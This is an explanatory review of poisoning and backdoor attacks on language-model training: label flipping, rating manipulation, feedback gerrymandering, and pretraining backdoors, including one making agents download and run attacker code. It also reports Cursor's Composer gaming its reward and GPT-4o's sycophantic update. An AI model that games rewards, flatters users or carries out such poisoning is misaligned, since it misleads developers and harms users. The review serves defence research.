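In Nika and colleagues' results, only the upper bounds on how many pairs an attacker needs to add grow in proportion to the dataset. These bounds prove that a certain number of pairs is enough, but leave open whether far fewer would do. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* nevertheless describes the results as showing that the number must grow in this way, and it presents flipping existing labels as the more practical threat.

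Flipping a label removes an honest pair's influence and adds a false one, so at the start of log-linear DPO training it shifts the summed gradient twice as far as adding the same false pair would. But an attacker who adds pairs can design them freely instead of having to work with those already in the dataset.

The studies also differ in their target models. Nika and colleagues allow a wide range of targets, including distant ones. Kusaka and colleagues start from the result of an existing 5% attack, and the SHP tests use targets constructed so that a few flipped labels can reach them. None of this work shows that a few false labels can move a model trained on a large dataset to any target an attacker chooses.

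### A defence that removes the most influential pairs

Yang and colleagues use the fixed gradient shift to build a defence. Flipping a label reverses $v$ but doesn't change its length, so a developer can compute the size of each pair's possible shift, $s = \beta\lVert v \rVert$, without knowing which labels are false. Their method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the largest $s$, whether or not their labels are false, and trains on the rest.

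Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives less weight to the K pairs with the highest scores, and the least to the highest-scoring pair. One setting adjusts it gradually from full trimming to ordinary DPO. In both versions the developer must choose K. The guarantee no longer applies if K is smaller than the true number of false labels, while too large a K discards or weakens more honest data than necessary.

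The guarantee limits how far the gradient on the attacked, trimmed data can stray from the gradient on the full honest dataset. With $s_{(1)}, s_{(2)}, \ldots$ as the scores from highest to lowest and $\delta$ as the highest score among the pairs that remain, the closed-form bound is

$$\frac{K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

The first fraction covers the honest information lost by trimming, and the second covers any false labels left in the data.

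Suppose N is 10,000 and K is 100, the top 100 pairs score 0.15 each, and the next pair scores 0.05. Without a defence, the attacker does most damage by flipping the top 100, which shifts the gradient by up to $100 \times 0.15 / 10{,}000 = 0.0015$. Trim-K removes those pairs, so the attacker can now shift the gradient by at most $100 \times 0.05 / 9{,}900$, or about 0.0005, a third as much. But adding the allowance for lost information, $(5 + 15)/10{,}000 = 0.0020$, raises the whole bound to about 0.0025.

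The defended model thus has a worse guarantee than the undefended one, but does not necessarily perform worse. The 0.0020 total assumes that every pair has the largest gradient its score allows, and that the discarded pairs' gradients point in exactly the opposite direction to the rest. If the discarded pairs were typical of the dataset, trimming would add nothing to the total, which would be at most 0.0005. The true worst case could be above or below 0.0015.

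The closed-form bound can never be smaller than the limit on the damage to an undefended model, whatever numbers are used. That limit is the sum of the top K scores divided by N, and the bound's first fraction always includes it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not show how methods rank or which will do best against a particular attack.

The gradient bound covers every set of up to K flips, including those chosen by an attacker who knows about the defence. Yang and colleagues also derive a limit on the final weights by dividing this bound by the curvature of the loss, a measure of how sharply the loss rises away from its lowest point, and assuming that training stays within a bounded region. The curvature can be very small, which makes the limit loose, so they also test versions with a distance penalty, which discourages the weights from moving away from the reference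 model. The penalty increases the curvature, but it also limits what the model learns from the honest data.

### Where the measured benefit comes from

The main experiment used 160,000 training pairs from SHP. A frozen text-embedding model turned each answer into 384 features, and the researchers trained only the weights on those features. They flipped 30% of the labels. They describe this rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks.

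The table shows how far each trained model was from one trained on honest labels, measured by KL divergence over 100 candidate answers per prompt. Zero means identical behaviour. KL divergence does not measure answer quality. In the targeted attack, the researchers tried to push the model in the opposite direction to honest training.

| Method | Random flips | False labels on the highest-scoring pairs | Targeted attack |
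|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with distance penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with distance penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with distance penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K did best when the false labels fell on exactly the pairs it removes. It removed all 48,000, and the remaining difference of 0.018 was the same as when the researchers trimmed a dataset with no false labels.

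Against the targeted attack, trimming alone made the result worse. The pairs it removed included only 42% of the false labels, and the other discarded pairs were honest and influential. The distance penalty produced most of the improvement, reducing the difference from 0.289 to 0.130 on its own. Adding Trim-K reduced it by a further 9%, to 0.118. The choice of pairs contributed to this reduction, since removing the same number at random while keeping the penalty gave a result 0.009 worse. With random flips or honest data, however, removing pairs at random worked slightly better than removing those with the highest scores.

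Further tests applied targeted attacks of different sizes to SHP, HH-RLHF and a pairwise version of UltraFeedback, with 6,000 training pairs from each. These figures come from comparing only two answers per prompt, so they are not on the same scale as those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with distance penalty | Trim-K with distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
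| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

At 30%, the penalty again accounted for nearly all of the benefit. At 5%, the defended models were further from the honest result than the undefended model, because the defence distorted training more than the attack did. Most attacks on full-size language models have used 5% or less, but many of these attacks relied on triggers, which these tests did not include.

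Choosing K is also difficult. With 20% of the labels flipped, the researchers selected the K that brought each model closest to the one trained on honest labels. In eight of nine runs of Trim-K without the penalty, the best choice was to remove nothing. A real developer could not make this comparison, because it requires a model trained on labels known to be honest.

A small test replaced the log-linear model with a neural network that had eight hidden units on top of frozen features. With 30% of the labels flipped, Trim-K with the penalty left a 19% smaller difference from honest training than the penalty alone. Recalculating the scores during training helped a little more. The mathematical guarantees do not cover this network, which is tiny compared with a language model.

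### Random errors and deliberate attacks

Many robust training methods assume that errors occur at random. One of them is rDPO, the variant of DPO for noisy labels that Fu and colleagues tested on a language model. It assumes that each label is wrong with the same probability, $\epsilon$, independently of the others, and replaces the ordinary loss $\ell(z)$ with

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(z) - \epsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

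When $\epsilon$ is 0.3, this equals $1.75\,\ell(z) - 0.75\,\ell(-z)$. Averaged over random flips, it equals the loss that honest labels would have given. In the SHP experiment with random flips, rDPO reduced the difference between the resulting model and one trained on honest labels from 0.041 to 0.010, the smallest of any method.

Deliberate flips do not cancel in this way, and the formula amplifies them. Each flip shifts the gradient by $\beta v/(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 2.5 times the ordinary shift when $\epsilon$ is 0.3. Under the targeted attack, rDPO ended at 1.079 and ordinary DPO ended at 0.289.

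DR-DPO did almost as badly, at 1.066. It gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, on the assumption that their labels are probably wrong. But once the model has begun to learn from the false labels, the pairs with a high loss may be the ones with correct labels.

A defense against adversaries cannot assume that labeling errors average out. Trim-K instead assumes a limit on the number of false labels and allows them to fall anywhere, so its guarantee covers random mistakes as a special case. The drawback is that it treats influential honest pairs as a risk.

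In the targeted test, however, WDPO and KLDPO scored 0.103 and 0.107, slightly better than the best version of Trim-K. Both methods are designed for cases where the people giving feedback differ from those the model will serve. Their scores stayed between about 0.09 and 0.11 in every test, including the one with no false labels, where ordinary DPO matched the honest result exactly.

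## Ratings from ordinary users and models that keep updating

The limits on label flips assume a fixed dataset that annotators label once. Many products also learn from their users' ratings, and developers retrain those products repeatedly. Developers know little about who is rating, since one person may hold several accounts, and users have no rating guidelines. Users also write their own prompts, so someone who wants to change the answers on one subject can ask only about that subject. Because users rate the current model's answers, each update changes the data for the next one.

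### Learning from reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the hearts that users of its Meta AI chatbot could give to answers. Users gave a heart to about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would receive one. For this training, Meta raised the share of answers with hearts to 10%, or 100,000 examples, which gave each heart about a hundred times its natural weight. A thousand false hearts would therefore make up 1% of the positive examples, despite being a tiny fraction of the chatbot's traffic.

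Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, so this reward model gave refusals lower scores even when they were appropriate. Filtering the training data with a small safety classifier barely helped. The team left adversarial examples in the data and relied on two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, to keep the chatbot's behaviour acceptable. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and either 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts, depending on the version.

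Meta then tested both versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each. The version with the lower weight received 9.7% more hearts than a model trained without them, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. The version with the higher weight received 28% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data, and the share of this version's answers containing the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Sometimes it said goodbye at every turn. If Meta had then trained on those conversations, the new data would have contained even more farewells and could have reinforced a chance association.

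### Updates every few hours

Some products repeat this loop several times a day. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, retrains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions users accept or reject. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar system for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. The company collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it. If the tests show no significant regression, the company releases the new checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). The cycle takes about five hours.

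In an A/B test, the edits of a model trained this way were 2.3% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. But the model also learned to exploit flaws in the reward system. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could not count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer started asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the number of edits was falling, and changed the reward.

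Nobody had tampered with the data in either case. A rule for dropping records had become part of what the model was trained on, so a developer who adds a filter against false ratings also has to check how the model responds to it.

Frequent updates can also hide gradual change. Suppose a developer compares each new version only with the one before it and accepts a loss of up to 1% on some measure of quality. Thirty updates at five-hour intervals take just over six days, and together they could lower that measure by 26% without failing any comparison. The developer could detect this drift by also comparing each version with a fixed older model.

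Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with on live users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will object. They add that this holds only if the reward captures what users want. Programmers find out fairly soon whether code works, but users of a general chatbot may be pleased by an answer that is bad for them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

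OpenAI ran into this problem with ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. Over 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the product. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Besides the new reward based on user ratings, the update included changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, and to the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

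The checks before release failed for related reasons. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), and its general tests looked good. The users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it. On Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

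OpenAI's account involves no attacker, and the ratings could all have been sincere. The A/B test offered little protection because it measured much the same user approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. Reward model scores can closely match the results of live tests. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the hearts model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. The score therefore predicts popularity well, but Han and colleagues recommend using it to block releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

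OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, sometimes offer an early version to volunteers, and announce even small updates. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the episode, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That is difficult because, as Han and colleagues warn, very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to model than a reaction to a single answer.

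### An attacker with only prompts and ratings

User ratings can distort a model even when they are sincere, and an attacker might use insincere ones to distort it on purpose. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, lists this as a way to poison a model without access to the developer's systems. The attacker prompts the model to give undesirable answers and rates them with a thumbs-up, and later training gradually shifts the model toward such answers.

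In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues at MIT and IBM (2025) tested how far such an attacker could get, assuming a user who chooses prompts and ratings but can't write the model's answers. Most attackers in earlier preference-poisoning experiments had more control. The user prompted the model so that it sometimes produced a false statement, then rated that statement highly. GPT-5 produced the planted statement in 43% of trials, so a frontier model's normal interface did not prevent this first step. The team carried out the second step, training on the ratings, only with small open models.

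The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 2,000 training examples, of which 200 (10%) came from the attacker. For the other 1,800, the team used UltraFeedback to stand in for honest users. It trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single ratings and does not need pairs. KTO lowers the loss

$$1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y) - z_0(x)\,]\big)$$

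where $f$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the logarithm of the same probability ratio that DPO uses, and $z_0(x)$ measures how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model on that prompt. A thumbs-up therefore makes an answer more likely, whatever the other possible answers were.

The table gives the share of planted answers after training. In the multiple-choice tests, the model had to choose between the planted answer and a sound one.

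| What the attacker planted | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented animals | 51% to 65% (5% before) | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | No clear effect |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

The two figures for invented animals come from two versions of the attack. Scores on a short test of general ability (knowledge and reasoning) hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at such scores would not notice the attack.

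A model that picked between two options at random would choose the false one half the time, so 51% on the multiple-choice questions shows only that the model no longer favored the true answer. When the team asked open questions about the animals or the news, the model went back to its earlier answers, even with 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave planted answers 16% of the time. An attacker who could write training examples directly got the false claim into 93% of open-ended answers with only 200 examples.

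Insecure code is the more worrying result because it appeared in answers to ordinary programming requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the model's earlier training, which had included the insecure pattern. The ratings therefore only had to make an existing behavior more common, whereas a new fact has to displace the answer the model would otherwise give.

The attack's success also depended on the training method. The abstract of *LLM Hypnosis* for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, presents the attack as persisting under DPO, but the rate of planted answers was only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The team calls this comparable to the KTO results, although it is far below KTO's 51% to 65%.

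The team also varied the number of honest ratings in the false-news experiment. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, and the team concludes that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. The simulation may have made the attack too easy, because the honest ratings came from UltraFeedback, which covers general subjects and rarely contradicts a false headline about a particular company or index. In a real product, many people ask about well-known institutions and would mark down false answers. An obscure subject lacks this protection, because the attacker may be the only person asking about it.

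All of these results come from experiments with a few planted claims and small models, including a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model used as a cross-check. Commercial products may have safeguards that the experiments lacked.

### Honest feedback from selected people

A person who controls the collection of ratings can steer a model even when every rating is truthful. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies a collector who decides which participants judge which items. Suppose one participant tends to call medical answers unsafe and another tends to call political answers unsafe. If the collector assigns each participant the subject they judge harshly, the model learns from more "unsafe" labels, even though both participants are truthful and do the same amount of work as before.

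The researchers simulated this with existing datasets in which many people had judged the same items. The collector saw participants' past judgments but not their judgments of the new items. In one test, 104 people each judged three of 104 chatbot conversations, and the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter language model on those judgments. The model flagged 16% of new conversations as unsafe when assignments were random and 72% when the collector chose them. On a different split of the same data, the figures were 0% and 5%.

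The size of the effect on text is very uncertain. In the largest text test, the collector's assignments appeared to lower the share of flagged conversations by 5.5 percentage points relative to two random assignments, but to raise it by 6.1 points relative to six others. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. Only three people judged each conversation, so chance also strongly influenced what the model learned.

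Results were steadier on a second dataset, in which 48 people rated hazards in road videos. The collector could raise the model's average score by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale or lower it by 3.5. Raising it increased the share of videos the model rated highly hazardous by 12 percentage points, and lowering it reduced that share by 9.

Steering results by choosing whose honest judgments to collect can also take nearly as few changes as falsifying labels. Liu and colleagues posed 120 problems in which a collector who knew everyone's opinions had to produce particular majority verdicts. Of these, 29 were impossible without false labels. Where a change was both necessary and possible, the collector had to replace between one and two judgments, by reassigning people, for every label that an attacker would have had to flip.

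The best remedy in these tests was to fix half of the assignments by a public rule that ignores past judgments. On the road videos, this cut the gap between models steered upward and models steered downward from 7.0 points to 2.8. It also leaves less freedom to match people with subjects they know well or times when they are available. Requiring each person to judge a fixed mix of content helped on the videos, but not clearly on text.

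Public ratings raise a similar problem. Users choose what to ask about, and a product that requests ratings after only some answers also influences whose opinions count on which subjects. The number of participants would not show either effect.

### Raters who exaggerate

Even without an attacker, raters may misreport their preferences to get more of what they like. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked whether a training method could remove this incentive. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the other raters do.

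In a small example adapted from their proof, one rater cares only about brevity and another only about detail. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on detail. Honest ratings give A a total value of 1 and B a total of 0.75, so a method that maximises the total picks A. Now suppose the first rater pretends to dislike detail as strongly as they like brevity. A's reported value to this rater drops from 0.5 to 0, so A's total falls to 0.5, below B's 0.75, and the method picks B. The first rater gains 0.25 by lying, and the second loses the full 0.5 they would have had from A.

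The researchers prove that, under one existing method, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. Full protection against such manipulation requires a strategyproof method, and they prove that with $k$ raters, any such method can, in the worst case, achieve no more than $1/k$ of the best possible total satisfaction, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, by which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options.

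Their alternative leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each quality, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. If five raters give brevity weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, both the mean and the median are 0.4. If the last rater claims a weight of 100 instead, the mean jumps to about 20 but the median stays at 0.4.

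Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the examples cover the possible behaviours, the most a rater can gain by lying is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of qualities and $n$ the number of comparisons per rater. The loss compared with the best possible model is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The first term comes from using a median when the goal is the average. It remains even if every rater is honest, no matter how many questions they answer, and only adding raters can reduce it. But more raters enlarge the second term. With four times as many raters, the first term halves, but each rater must answer 16 times as many questions to keep the second from growing.

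This approach suits a panel of hired annotators better than the public. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand messages, the system would learn almost nothing about an individual user. The median also counts each account as a separate person, so someone with many accounts can still shift it. The guarantees also require that preferences be weighted sums of known qualities and that the model be able to adjust each quality independently.

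### Limits per user, delays and staged release

A simpler precaution is to cap how many ratings from one account enter the training data. If a developer counted at most five per account, the 200 poisoned examples in the experiment on Zephyr would require 40 accounts instead of one. That makes an attack more work, but accounts are often easy to get. The cap also discards ratings from the most active users, who may know the product best. To enforce it, the developer has to keep ratings linked to identities, which reduces privacy.

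Limiting the combined weight of all user ratings works even when the developer cannot tell accounts apart. Meta tried this with weights of 0.1 and 0.3. The lower weight prevented the model's worst behaviors, but the gain in heart reactions was about two-thirds smaller than with the higher weight.

Developers can hold ratings back before training to look for coordinated campaigns and screen the ratings statistically. For Composer, however, a one-day delay would mean training on ratings from users of a model almost five versions old. Jackson and colleagues try to train each model on its own recent output, because older data make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

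Staged release limits how many people use a faulty model. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for next-edit suggestions in its Copilot coding assistant. It tests each one offline, then has engineers at GitHub and Microsoft use it in their daily work, and then uses the most promising ones to handle a small percentage of real requests. This process takes time, and a small trial can miss a lot. Even with a million prompts for each version, Meta's estimate of a 9.7% rise in hearts had a margin of error of 9 percentage points (0.7% to 18.7%), and halving that margin would take four times as many prompts. A backdoor that responds to one prompt in a million would be triggered about once in a trial of that size.

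A small trial is also easier to manipulate. At Meta's rates, a million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts, so a 9.7% rise is fewer than 100 extra hearts. Random assignment makes manipulation harder because it spreads an attacker's accounts across the versions, but the attacker could still give hearts to answers that showed the behaviour they wanted.

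## Poison carried over from earlier training stages and downloaded models

Most teams start with an open language model they download or one that colleagues have trained, then add their own instruction data and feedback. Even if every label they collect is honest, the starting model may contain a backdoor. Clean feedback sometimes removes the backdoor. In the experiments so far, this has depended largely on whether the later training contradicted the planted behaviour.

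### A fixed number of documents

Pretraining is the stage most open to outside tampering, because developers collect much of its text from the public web. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of that text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

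The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The table compares this result with what an attacker would need if success depended on the percentage of training data that was poisoned. It uses the average length of the poisoned documents, 1,680 tokens.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
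|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share made up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed for a constant 0.0035% | 250 | about 5,400 |
| Documents needed for a constant 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

Attackers need a constant number of poisoned documents, not a constant percentage of the dataset, so their work doesn't grow with the dataset and developers can't protect a model by adding more clean text. Filtering still helps, because if a filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant 2,500 to get 250 through.

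Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the dilution. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The formula they fitted to these results is

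$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number an attacker needs for any given success rate by only about five. Other formulas could fit the same results, so it is unsafe to extend this one to much larger datasets.

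Anthropic describes the gibberish backdoor as simple and low-stakes. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. It is unknown whether a near-constant number of poisoned documents would also be enough for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Anthropic also points out that attackers face a more basic difficulty in getting their documents into a developer's dataset.

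A team choosing a model to build on therefore cannot assume that a huge training set makes the model safer. However, these models had not yet been post-trained, so the result does not show that 250 poisoned documents can corrupt the product the team eventually releases.

### What clean training removed

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO with clean data. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect: one made models produce gibberish, another made them reveal the private contents of a prompt, and the third made them favour a chosen product or false fact. The gibberish attack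 also survived with only 0.001% of the tokens poisoned.

The fourth attack, meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests, did not persist. This is likely because the clean safety data trained the model to refuse such requests but included nothing about gibberish or leaked prompts.

Souly and colleagues' smaller tests fit this explanation. They took GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had learned to switch into German and trained them on German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Similar training reduced it almost to zero in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. But these examples were chosen to oppose the planted behaviour, and a team that downloads a model does not know what that behaviour is.

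Further training on a large amount of ordinary clean data can also suppress a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training on about 100,000 harmless examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Few teams would train on that much data as a precaution, and the result may not apply to backdoors that entered during pretraining.

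Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic experiment in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety post-training. They were more persistent in larger models. However, the researchers had planted them by deliberate fine-tuning, which requires more access than publishing a web page. Lai and colleagues' finding that clean reinforcement learning can strengthen planted behaviour is another reason not to treat post-training as a cleaning step.

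### Backdoors in agents

An agent that runs commands on a computer can do far more damage than a chatbot that produces gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, tested whether an outsider could plant a backdoor in such an agent only by adding text to its pretraining data. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR, all on clean data. When the trigger appeared, a successfully backdoored agent would issue a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

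They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was a type of file path that could appear naturally in a user's request. The table gives the results for the largest model.

| Last clean stage completed | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| DPO | 91.3% | 13.8% |
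| RLVR | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these figures, an attack on a test prompt counts as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. If all prompts were equally susceptible, a 92.7% success rate would correspond to a chance of about 8% per attempt. That is much lower than 92.7%, but still serious for an agent that many people use every day.

The clean stages probably had so little effect because they taught the agent general behavior and never showed it the right response to the trigger. Just after pretraining, the models seldom issued the command because they had not yet learned the chat format the agent uses. Supervised fine-tuning made them issue it more often. A team that tests a downloaded base model should therefore repeat the tests after its own instruction training.

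Ordinary quality tests would not detect the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned one, and the poisoned agents never issued the command on a standard set of command-line tasks. With the file-path trigger, the final success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the next and 92.7% for the largest. All three models are tiny by current standards, and it is not known whether the trend continues in larger ones.

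At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, this attack used 100 million tokens of poison, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used for the gibberish backdoor. In a single run with the rare-string trigger, the researchers cut the poison to about 500,000 tokens, spread over 2,500 documents. The finished agent then issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each, although a similar amount of text had reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' study.

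The attack planted one fixed command, so the experiment doesn't show whether poisoned web text could teach an agent to insert flaws suited to each program it edits. *Agentic Backdoors* recommends, but does not test, controls on what the agent can do, such as running it in an isolated environment and having a person approve risky commands. These controls are attractive to a team using someone else's model because the team doesn't have to find the backdoor first.

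### Poison split between stages

The June 2026 study *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* examined an attacker who can poison data in more than one stage of post-training. It tested a backdoor that made Llama and Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) in the supervised fine-tuning data gave the attack a success rate above 90% at that stage. DPO or PPO on clean data then reduced the rate to nearly zero.

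Preference training appeared to have removed the backdoor, but a small amount of poison in the preference data, using the same trigger, brought it back. The table shows the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model after DPO.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

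The researchers present the second and third rows as equal budgets totaling 1.5% each, but the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. If the team used all of the roughly 42,500 harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF, the attack on DPO alone took about 640 false records and the split attack about 450. Splitting the poison was therefore more efficient than it appears from the percentages.

PPO was harder to attack. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect by itself, and the same was true of poisoning the fine-tuning data. Doing both produced a working backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest Qwen model. Rando and Tramèr had found that poisoning 5% of the reward model's data was enough without poisoning an earlier stage. The models in the newer study had first trained on thousands of refusals, which may explain the difference.

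A clean training stage between two poisoned ones can still protect the model. When the researchers ran clean DPO between poisoned fine-tuning and PPO with a poisoned reward model, the early backdoor largely disappeared and the later poison did not restore it. Poison introduced during the DPO stage, however, persisted through PPO.

The revival also depended on one attacker, or several working together, using the same trigger throughout. When two attackers used different triggers, each trigger had a separate effect and the later one dominated. The greatest danger is therefore a supplier who provides both the starting model and some of the preference data. A team can reduce this risk by buying its feedback from a company with no connection to the model's publisher. It should also test the finished model, because tests after earlier stages can miss poison that works only in combination with poison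 added later.

### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean examples to a poisoned dataset can in some cases strengthen a backdoor. Researchers had generally expected this to weaken the backdoor or at least leave it unchanged. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt included the same trigger. The resulting model never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 similar lists without the trigger, written by a copy without those instructions, the model answered in German 72% of the time with the trigger and never without it.

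Their explanation is that the poisoned examples by themselves don't show what the hidden trait belongs to. The task and the trigger always appear together, and training tends to link the trait to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task rule out that link and leave the trigger. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

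Here $L$ is the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, and $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean examples to 1 for closely matching ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the team's illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

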